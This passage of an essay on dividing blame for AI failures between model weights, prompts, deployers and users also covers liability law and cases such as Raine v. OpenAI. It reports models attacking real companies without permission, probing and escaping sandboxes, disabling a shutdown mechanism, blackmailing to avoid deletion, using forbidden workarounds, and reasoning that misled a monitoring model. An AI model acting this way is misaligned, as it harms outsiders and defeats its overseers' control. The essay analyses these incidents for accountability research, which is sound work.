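| **No reminder** | 0% |

In July, Anthropic thought it likely that Claude would never have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. That may be right, since an instruction at the start could keep the model from forming the plan. But an instruction that loses more than half its effect in three turns might not last through a run of nearly 1,900 actions. A rerun from the middle can't show whether a clearer prompt at the start would have kept Claude offline.

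Anthropic also stands by the part of its first verdict that said isolating the exercises from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. The open connection was therefore a but-for cause of the harm, even if the model was also at fault.

### Permission and a way out

Signs of reality made no difference to Opus 4.7 either, but for another reason. Its reasoning already called the website real. When asked during the attack, it said in 75 per cent of answers that it had authorisation. Anthropic therefore tried editing the evidence about permission:

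| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| **A record showing that the business was years old** | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| **A banner saying that access was not permitted** | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| **A note from the operator forbidding access** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

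The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version. If that is the number, the first two rows differ by a single rerun. The banner had a large effect. For Opus 4.7, the missing information about permission made much more difference than the missing evidence of reality. An investigator who had edited only the evidence of reality would have concluded that the prompt hardly mattered.

The weights still contributed. Opus 4.7 needed no new information to question who owned the site or whether it had permission, but it did so in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When the researchers asked who exactly had given it permission, and whether that covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

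The internal research model had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, so the stop that the July post described as encouraging was probably luck. If the model had a fresh 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, 43 per cent of runs would stop within 100 actions. If the same reasoning carried over from one block to the next, many runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

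The model's rate of stopping fell from 5.5 per cent to zero when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one or made other details look fake. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped every time when the opening said that the company was real, never when it said that the internet was simulated, and 14 per cent of the time when it was neutral. The neutral opening is a useful control. Its result suggests that interfering with the reasoning can raise the rate a little whatever the added words say, although the difference may be due to chance.

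Another edit that worked on this model added a command for ending the task without penalty if the test environment had failed, without addressing what was real. In reruns from the point where the model found that its target was gone, it always used the command within four turns. In reruns from a later point, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had such a command, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. That model tried to give up, failed, tried seven more times and ended up inside a third party's machine. I find it hard to attribute this incident mainly to an urge to attack, though the model also never questioned whether it had permission.

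### The shutdown dispute

Clarifying the instructions gave a less ambiguous result in an earlier dispute. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that models working on maths problems sometimes disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. This could be a sign of self-preservation. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda then investigated the setting and found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or comply with the shutdown instruction. When the prompt said clearly that the shutdown instruction had priority, the behaviour disappeared.

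This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, because a model with such a drive should have resisted the clearer instruction too. It is weaker evidence against a slight preference for carrying on, which a clear order could override. The weights may still be part of the explanation, because a different model might have read the ambiguous instruction the other way and let itself be shut down. To find out how much the weights mattered, an investigator would have to compare different models under the ambiguous prompt.

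Mythos 5 responded differently. Making its situation clearer changed its remarks long before it changed its actions. But it too stopped once a statement was blunt enough, so the two cases differ in how much clarity the model needed. An investigator who tried only the bluntest edit would have seen the same result in both cases and might have attributed both to confusion.

The post describes the shutdown case as one of ten in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 responded to threats of deletion with blackmail in 86 per cent of runs. Removing an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals" reduced this to 18 per cent. The instruction clearly mattered, but removing it left a substantial rate of blackmail unexplained. The post collects these cases to show that innocent explanations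 are common, so the list can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Changing a prompt gradually can distinguish between explanations better than a single edit. The same post describes a test in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small software change that many existing errors blocked. In 13 per cent of runs, it used a forbidden workaround instead of fixing the errors. The researchers suspected laziness, which would mean fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly as they removed errors. They also asked the model what someone else ought to do in the same situation. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have answered that the errors could stay, but it never did.

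### Giving the transcript to another model

To test the weights, Anthropic gave other Claude models the transcripts up to the point where the original model was about to do something harmful. It then counted how often each model declined to proceed on the next turn:

| | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model that wrote the transcript** | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
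| **Opus 4.8** | 80% | about 25% | about 48% |
| **Opus 5** | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 85% | 75% | 82% |

If the investigator has only Mythos 5's transcript and replaces the model with Opus 5, the failure disappears and seems to have come entirely from the weights. With the research model's transcript, the same replacement changes nothing. Which model is more cautious also depends on the transcript, since Opus 5 is more cautious than Mythos 5.1 on the first and far less cautious on the second. Even Mythos 5 declined in 38 per cent of reruns of the research model's transcript, while the research model itself almost never declined.

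The top row probably exaggerates how bad the original models were. Anthropic chose these transcripts because they went wrong, and each contains a long stretch of the original model's reasoning for continuing. Another model reads that reasoning as text it might never have written. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, which also arose with the teams of cheating agents, and adds that one turn poorly predicts what a model would do over many.

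The measured rate also depends on what counts as proceeding. Mythos 5 proceeded in about 77 per cent of reruns in this test, but in the test with signs of reality it acted outside the environment in only about 45 per cent of reruns from the same point. The two tests used different measures, and another language model graded the reruns in both. Anthropic advises more caution about individual rates like these than about comparisons between conditions with the same grader.

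Anthropic tested the edited versions of each transcript only on the model that had written it, and tested other models only on the unedited versions. That fills one row and one column of the table, much as xAI's ablations filled the top row for Grok. Testing other models on the edited transcripts would fill in missing combinations. For instance, if Opus 5 also stopped at a banner denying permission, that would suggest that the banner works for several models. If Opus 5 ignored the banner, Opus 4.7's good response would be partly due to something specific to Opus 4.7.

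A better comparison of models, though without any edits, came about by accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of the runs. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. That leaves one of the other 79 runs, or about 1 per cent. Every model began the challenge from the start, so none continued from another's reasoning.

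The AISI incident also weakens the explanation that Anthropic gave in July for its own incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and hadn't told the models to avoid it. Mythos 5 therefore acted against outsiders even though the test wasn't misconfigured. But the model still had to work out what it was allowed to do online, so the prompt could have contributed in this case too.

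### Starting again in a replica

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Every model started from the beginning, and another AI system simulated the surrounding world. Anthropic counted how many of the 150 runs included a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

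| | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 82% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 39% |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 33% |
| **Opus 5** | 31% |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 27% |
| **Opus 4.7** | 22% |
| **Opus 4.6** | 21% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 12% |

The weights clearly made a large difference here, but how large depends on the replacement, as it did with Jane's genes. By the epidemiologists' formula, 52 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs are attributable to its weights if the alternative is Opus 4.8, and 85 per cent if the alternative is Sonnet 5. Anthropic's two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, which Anthropic emphasises, but slightly worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs.

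The ranking doesn't carry over to every other test, so a single score for a model's "aggression" would hide these differences. Some tasks could be finished only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment for running programs). In these, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate, at 70 per cent. In a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models carried out the attack, including Mythos 5.

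The absolute rates are less useful, because the system that played the surrounding world was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often the replica's conditions occur in real use. Also, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake, which in the replica was true. Mythos 5's reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs, and in the other 24 per cent it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. A model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation might be harmless outside one.

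An investigator can simulate the incident and ask the model directly about the people it is targeting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI did this with copies of their own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. I think this is right for Mythos 5, because its mistakes about reality outside the replica all favoured continuing the task. For a model with no such record, a correct remark that the test is a simulation seems a better excuse.

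### Searching the training

None of these tests shows why Mythos 5's weights were different. Anthropic searched its reinforcement learning for episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. It found mild examples in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and about 2 per cent late in training. If the rewards had consistently encouraged this behaviour, it should have become more common.

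The researchers also looked for the excuse used in the incident, that reckless or dishonest actions are acceptable because nothing is real. It appeared in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in computer tasks with a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites in those tasks were mock-ups. Anthropic plausibly suggests that models trained largely in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But in one group of such tasks, the excuse appeared in 0.14 per cent of Mythos 5's late episodes and 0.21 per cent of Opus 5's, even though Opus 5 behaved much better in the replica. Counting suspicious episodes gives an investigator possible causes, but this one doesn't predict the models' behaviour very well.

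Retraining is a stronger test. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued the training with more "alignment environments". These include tasks that the researchers have made impossible on purpose, where the only rewarded behaviour is to accept failure and leave the obstacle alone. They then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, in 12 simulated scenarios:

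| | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| **The shared starting point** | 6 | 5.2 |
| **Continued as Mythos 5** | 4 | 4.1 |
| **Continued with more alignment environments** | 2 | 2.8 |

Because both versions were trained from the same weights, this is evidence that the choice of training tasks made a difference. An earlier comparison was less clear. Before release, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment environments and one without them, and chose the second. That version scored slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. It was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the environments were not the only difference between the two versions. Anthropic now thinks leaving the environments out probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

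The scores measure biased reasoning, not break-ins, and models with worse scores don't always do more harm. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had slightly worse average scores than Mythos 5 but did much less harm in the replica. So the retraining shows how to reduce one factor in the failure, but it doesn't show that retraining would have prevented the PyPI attack.

Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encourage cheating. In the simplified Hugging Face test, that version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while the ordinary version never did, so training on cheating can evidently produce this kind of attack. But Mythos 5 never carried it out either, so we can't infer from this result where Mythos 5's own behaviour came from. Anthropic found no single root cause in Mythos 5's training, and there may not be one.

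### Stated beliefs and suspected tests

Both Anthropic's July verdict and much of its later evidence depend on what models wrote about their situation. Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions changed with how the researchers asked. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers normally, and in 27 per cent when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

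A model's explanations can also mislead whoever is monitoring it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5's transcript to a second model to flag dangerous behaviour, and the second model flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the second model flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July.

Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's activations into written descriptions, but this helped only a little. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. The descriptions for 44 of those actions contained some sign that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats these results as weak. The edited transcripts are better evidence because they don't depend on the model knowing why it acts or reporting its reasons honestly.

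Edited transcripts have their own weakness, because the model may notice that something is wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well, but one that suspects a harmless game may behave worse, as all the Claude models seem to have done in the replica. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also mentions Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular misdeed and then chose to commit it. An investigator therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that the true failure rate is higher, or lower, than the measured one.

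Newer models don't always behave better in simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This result is hard to explain if awareness of tests grows with ability and always improves behaviour.

Somebody also has to choose which edits to try and which models to swap in. Anthropic made those choices for its own incidents, and its published swaps used only Claude models. It has signed an agreement for an outside investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had already examined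 OpenAI's case, in which agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack over several days. METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With those facts and the same access to the models as Anthropic, outsiders could choose their own edits and swaps. They could also run Anthropic's edited transcripts on other models, since Anthropic tried them only on the models that wrote them.

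## Who should answer for a failure that needed both?

Suppose an investigator reruns the refund assistant's conversation many times and finds that the false promise almost never appears under the plain prompt or with model A. As far as anyone can tell, the pressing prompt and model B's weights were both but-for causes. The customer has still lost money, and somebody has to decide who owes it to her.

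The developer of model B might have measured its 60 per cent failure rate under pressing prompts and told nobody. Or it might have published the figure with a warning, which the company's staff read before using the prompt anyway. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so any method of dividing them, including Shapley's, gives the same shares. But most people would blame the developer more in the first case and the company more in the second.

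Who should answer for the failure therefore depends partly on facts that aren't in the table. Control matters, because the company could have deleted a sentence in a minute, while only the developer could retrain the model. Foresight matters too, and Chockler and Halpern include it in their definition of blame. So do people's duties. A fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a match, but nobody had a duty to keep oxygen out of the forest. Someone is also at fault if they took less care than a reasonable person would have taken with the same control, knowledge and duties. The size of a cause may matter as well, though philosophers disagree about whether a cause of a single event has a size.

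### Should blame follow the size of the cause?

Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that people who do wrong should pay only for the part of a loss that their wrongdoing contributed. His example is a car crash caused by a driver's drunkenness and the rain together. He compares how probable the crash was given each cause and the ordinary background. In *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), which swaps two results that the article had printed the wrong way round, the probabilities are 0.9 for drunkenness and 0.2 for rain:

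drunkenness: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

rain: 0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.18

On this principle the driver would owe about 82 per cent of the victim's loss, and the victim would have to bear the rest.

One way to apply the formula to the refund promise is to treat model A and the plain prompt as the ordinary background. The chance of failure is 2 per cent with only the pressing prompt and 3 per cent with only model B's weights, so the prompt contributed two-fifths and the weights three-fifths. But at least 55 of model B's 60 failures needed both, and the formula splits the blame for them using failure rates from two products that the company never sold. One more failure in a hundred runs of model A with the pressing prompt would make the shares equal, even though the customer's conversation would be the same. The result could also be harsh for the customer, who only asked about a refund. If the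 developer had taken every reasonable care, there would be no wrongdoing behind the weights, and she would have to bear three-fifths of the loss herself.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that one event can be more of a cause of an outcome than another. They agree that people can deserve different amounts of blame for the same outcome, but think other things that come in degrees, such as negligence, can explain why. Suppose two directors bankrupt a company. One was mildly careless, as many directors are, and lost a million dollars. The other took out unauthorised loans and skipped basic checks, but lost only a hundred thousand. If we care about negligence, we can blame the second director more without deciding who was more of a cause.

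Who contributed most to a jointly written paper depends on what you measure. One author might have supplied the idea, another put in most of the hours and a third written most of the words. The same applies to a refund promise. The pressing prompt is a sentence long and the weights did all the arithmetic, but the company could have changed the sentence in a minute. Each of these facts may be relevant to some decision, but it is hard to see what we would gain by combining them into one number called causation.

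Baron and colleagues object only to ranking the causes of a particular event. They make an exception for general claims, such as that in some population smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is. Testers can therefore still compare how far different prompts raise a failure rate.

Their view fits the two versions of the refund story better than Kaiserman's does, because what changed between the versions was negligence. But negligence has no unit either, and sometimes a liable party wasn't negligent. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld thinks such a defendant can be compared with a careless plaintiff by combining a comparative-responsibility statute with judgements about how similar each imagined alternative is to what really happened. This brings back the problem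 of choosing the alternatives.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person's responsibility for a harm doesn't reduce another's. Much of the pressure to divide blame between deployer and developer comes from assuming that it does. In his view, if two gunmen fire at once and either bullet would have killed the victim, each is fully responsible for the death. He thought the same when the victim would have survived one bullet, which is closer to the refund case. On Kaiserman's principle, each gunman in that second case would owe only part of the damages. On either view, the damages have a fixed total because the victim shouldn't collect twice, so a court can hold two firms fully responsible and still have to decide how much each pays.

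### Does the last person to act take the blame?

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act often breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. In their example, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, the smoker caused the forest fire. If the flames are about to die and a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, the second person caused it.

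Although deployers and users nearly always act after the developer, few deployers resemble the person with the petrol, so this principle excuses developers less often than it might seem to. The staff who wrote the pressing prompt wanted happy customers and did not intend the model to make false promises. A deployer who asked for answers as Python strings, and so set off the hidden trigger in Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o, would have acted without full information.

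A deliberate wrong doesn't always excuse the earlier one that made it possible. In 1948 an English court considered a decorator who had left his client's front door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The decorator had to pay because he was supposed to lock the door to keep thieves out. A developer that offers the public a chatbot with safeguards against dangerous requests is in a similar position when a safeguard fails, at least if the developer should have expected that kind of request.

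Zimmerman doubted that a later person's involvement was special. If a can of petrol had fallen onto the dying flames by some freak accident, the smoker's responsibility would seem to be reduced just as much, even though nobody else was to blame. Some courts also tend to put more weight on the person who acted first. Alexi, a legal research company, quotes a 2010 British Columbia judgment saying that the first party to be negligent is usually more at fault than one whose negligence resulted from the first party's. Under the same judgment, indifference to the results and deliberate departures from safety rules are worse than other mistakes. So the order of events can count for or against a developer, depending on what the later person knew and why they acted.

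### Who could have done what

Five kinds of people or firms can have a hand in a failure:

| | What they control | What they can usually know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | The original training, and what it tells its customers about the model | How the model responds to a wide range of prompts |
| **Fine-tuner** | Later training on extra examples | What the examples teach, but perhaps not their side effects |
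| **Deployer** | The choice of model, the system prompt, the tools and who may use the product | What the product is for and who uses it |
| **User** | Their own messages | Their own intentions, but rarely the system prompt |
| **Third party whose text reaches the model** | A web page, email or document | Often not even that a model will read it |

A third party may have written an ordinary web page or planted hidden instructions in one. Someone who plants instructions acts as deliberately as the person with the petrol. But the deployer chose to let the model read strangers' text and act on it even though such attacks are well known, so the deployer is also rather like the decorator.

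When one firm trains the model and writes the system prompt, as xAI did with Grok, it answers for both. xAI's statement that the root cause was independent of the language model may have helped its engineers, but it gave an injured person no reason to sue anyone else. A firm in this position can't reduce what it owes by shifting blame between its own departments, though it can still blame users or contractors. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, for instance, the exercises reached the real internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside company.

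The refund case is harder, because the company wrote the system prompt for a model that another firm had trained. The company is responsible to its customer first. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and, without any evidence about how the chatbot worked, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

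Whether the company can recover some of the money from the developer should depend on what each could have found out. The company was clearly careless, because it could have tried its own prompt on model B a hundred times before releasing the product, and a failure rate of 60 per cent would have been obvious. The developer couldn't have tested that exact sentence, but businesses often tell their assistants to keep customers happy, and a developer could easily test a few such instructions. If it knew that model B was unusually likely to invent refunds and said nothing, it shares the fault. When the failure depends on a hidden trigger, more of the fault lies with whoever did the fine-tuning, because they had a better chance of noticing that the training data was full of insecure code, and a deployer can't reasonably test every output format for Nazi sympathies.

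Sometimes nobody wrote the harmful text. Bućan and colleagues point out that a system can derive a steering profile from a user's earlier sessions and refine it by automatic optimisation. Their experiment used twelve personas written in advance, so it shows what such a text can do once it is in place, but not what automatically generated profiles usually contain.

In a hypothetical case, a man has used an assistant for a year and often complains when it raises objections. The assistant's software uses the model to summarise his history as "prefers agreement, dislikes caveats" and adds that line to every prompt. One day he says that he plans to stop taking his heart medicine, and the assistant agrees that he knows his own body best. The line came from his complaints, but he never asked for agreement about medicine. The model wrote the line and then followed it, so the weights helped to produce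 the prompt as well as the reply, much as a child who likes reading helps to fill a home with books.

Although the profile had no author, a firm decided to build profiles, chose what could go into them and put them where the model would treat them as instructions. We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash even if he had lost control of the car, because he had control when he started drinking. The firm likewise had control when it designed the feature, and it could have foreseen the problem because sycophancy is a well-known fault in language models. It could have kept profiles out of medical conversations or tested the assistant with profiles like this one.

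A user shares some responsibility if he deliberately built up a history to get round the safeguards. But if he didn't know the line was there, a settings page where he could have deleted it gave him little real control. The firm should also keep a copy of the profile as it stood on the day of the failure. If the software overwrites the profile every night, an investigator can't rerun the conversation, and the firm would benefit from having destroyed the evidence.

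### How courts manage without dividing the cause

Courts have long dealt with indivisible harms. Under joint and several liability, when two wrongdoers cause a single harm, the injured person can collect full compensation from either of them. The one who pays can then seek a contribution from the other. The injured person doesn't have to work out each wrongdoer's share, and doesn't lose money if one of them is bankrupt.

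The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has a volume on apportioning liability. It tells courts to divide damages by cause where they can, and then to assign percentages of responsibility for each part they can't divide. If the refund company had made some false promises before it introduced the pressing prompt and others afterwards, a court could separate the two groups, but it couldn't divide a single promise this way.

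For the indivisible parts, the *Restatement* lists two kinds of factor. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew of the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. So causal strength counts, as Kaiserman would want, but the *Restatement* gives no formula or fixed weight for it. The American Law Institute also separates factual cause from the scope of liability. Being a but-for cause is usually enough for factual cause, but liability also requires that the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

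The percentages can look odd. In a Californian case, after an attack in a bar's car park, the jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to the attacker, 20 per cent to the bar for poor security and 5 per cent to the victim. In an Arizona case, an emergency operator gave a domestic violence call too low a priority, and the caller was murdered. The jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to the city and 25 per cent to the murderer, and the state's highest court let the verdict stand. These percentages express a judgement about how badly each party behaved, which is then used to divide the damages, and nobody could have obtained them by measuring causes.

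The consequences of such a judgement vary by place. Many American states have limited joint liability. California generally keeps it for losses such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. A jury's division of blame between developer and deployer could therefore affect how much an injured person receives there, particularly if the deployer is a small firm without insurance.

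### What the new statutes add

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products placed on the market after that date. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, software is a product and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. It also covers makers of defective components and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. A language model inside another firm's assistant would probably count as a component. Courts will have to decide whether a new system prompt is a substantial modification.

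A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to go on learning. If several firms are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A firm can't reduce what it owes the injured person because a third party also helped to cause the damage, though it can if the injured person was at fault. So a developer whose defective model injured someone would owe that person just as much even if the deployer's prompt was also a cause, and would have to seek a contribution from the deployer afterwards.

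Under the directive, a court can also order a firm to disclose the evidence it holds, and must presume that the product was defective if the firm refuses. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The refund customer, who has lost only money, would have to rely on another law.

The EU's AI Act sets duties and mostly leaves compensation to other laws. It uses "deployer" more narrowly than usual, to mean an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A firm that sells an assistant under its own name is normally a "provider" of an AI system, even if someone else trained the model. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and tell firms that build on them about their capabilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce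 serious risks and report serious incidents.

For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, providers must manage risks and test their systems. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and have competent people oversee it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Once they apply, a breach could also help an injured person prove a defect, because the directive presumes one when a product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that person suffered.

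Fine-tuners fit awkwardly into this scheme. Under guidance that the European Commission issued in 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The researchers who made GPT-4o praise Nazis by training it on insecure code would have used a tiny fraction of that, so computing power is a poor guide to who changed a model's behaviour. A fine-tuner that sells a finished product still has duties as the provider of that product.

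California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a developer can still blame the deployer's prompt or the user's messages. OpenAI blamed the user's messages in its best-known case.

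### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for strict liability and negligence, each covering the product's design and its warnings. OpenAI trained the model, GPT-4o, and ran the product, so the dispute over the prompt concerns what Adam wrote.

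In November 2025 OpenAI denied that it was to blame for Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and called for his chats to be read in full (ThePrint, *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*). Its lawyers argued that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, and the family replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety (The Decoder). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

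If OpenAI's account is right, Adam's messages were a but-for cause of the replies he received, but that doesn't settle the defence. In California, misuse excuses a manufacturer completely only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers lie about their age and their reasons, and claiming that a dangerous question is for a story is one of the oldest ways to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The hundred referrals count in OpenAI's favour as warnings, but they may also count against it, because they suggest that the system kept detecting a risk and the conversations continued anyway. Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't help OpenAI much either, because it requires a free and informed choice, which a child in despair hardly makes.

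On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered that Raine be coordinated with similar suits. No court had ruled on these arguments by then, and the order did not decide the misuse defence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 and said they would be on hold until a trial judge was assigned.

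### What a developer should have to expect

Nearly every failure goes away under some other prompt, so if developers could escape liability by proving that the prompt was a but-for cause, they would almost never be liable. But nearly every failure also depends on the weights, and if that were enough for liability, developers would have to pay for every crime in which somebody used their models.

OpenAI faces a claim closer to that second extreme in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about his plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Whether or not that is true, it is the right kind of argument, because a court can assess foresight and duty without dividing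 blame between his messages and the weights.

If developers had to answer for every use, they would have good reason to make their models refuse harmless questions about medicines or chemistry, and to sell only to large customers that could share the risk. Deployers would have less reason to test their own prompts if they expected the developer to pay. These effects are hard to estimate, and companies facing lawsuits have an interest in exaggerating them.

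The opposite danger seems more serious at present, mainly because developers hold more of the evidence. A developer has the weights, its own test results and often the conversation logs, while a bereaved family may have only a transcript. State governments have also begun to sue, and they can afford experts that most families can't. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight American states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases on 14 October 2026.

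A sensible rule would hold a developer responsible for failures under prompts that a careful firm would have expected and tested, including badly written ones and common attempts to get round safeguards. Deployers would answer for instructions whose effects they could have discovered by testing, and users for deliberate and unusual efforts to cause harm. These responsibilities can overlap, so a developer could still be at fault even if the deployer was careless. Comparing model B with model A would provide useful evidence of fault. If similar models fail in 2 per cent of runs under an ordinary commercial prompt and model B fails in 60 per cent, its developer should have to explain why it didn't notice, or why it said nothing.

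## Does the larger cause show what to fix?

Deciding who pays for one false refund promise does not prevent the next. Somebody still has to change the prompt, the model or something around them, and the cause that seems larger is not necessarily the best place to start. Lewontin began his 1974 paper with a similar point about medicine. The geneticist Newton Morton had just warned against using a trait's heritability to predict how well treatment would work, and Lewontin agreed. A trait with a heritability of 1 can still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, he wrote, nobody could ever cure an inborn error of metabolism, which is "patently untrue".

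Phenylketonuria is an inborn error of this kind. A child with the disorder has two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of the protein in most foods. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and severely damages the growing brain. Many countries test newborns for it, and affected babies who start a low-phenylalanine diet within the first few weeks usually develop normally.

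If every baby eats ordinary food, their diets don't differ in the way that matters, so genes account for nearly all the variation in who suffers this damage, and its heritability is close to 1. Once doctors put some of the affected children on a restrictive diet, diet explains much of the variation too, although the gene still works the same way. Doctors generally advise patients to follow the diet for life because it doesn't repair the gene.

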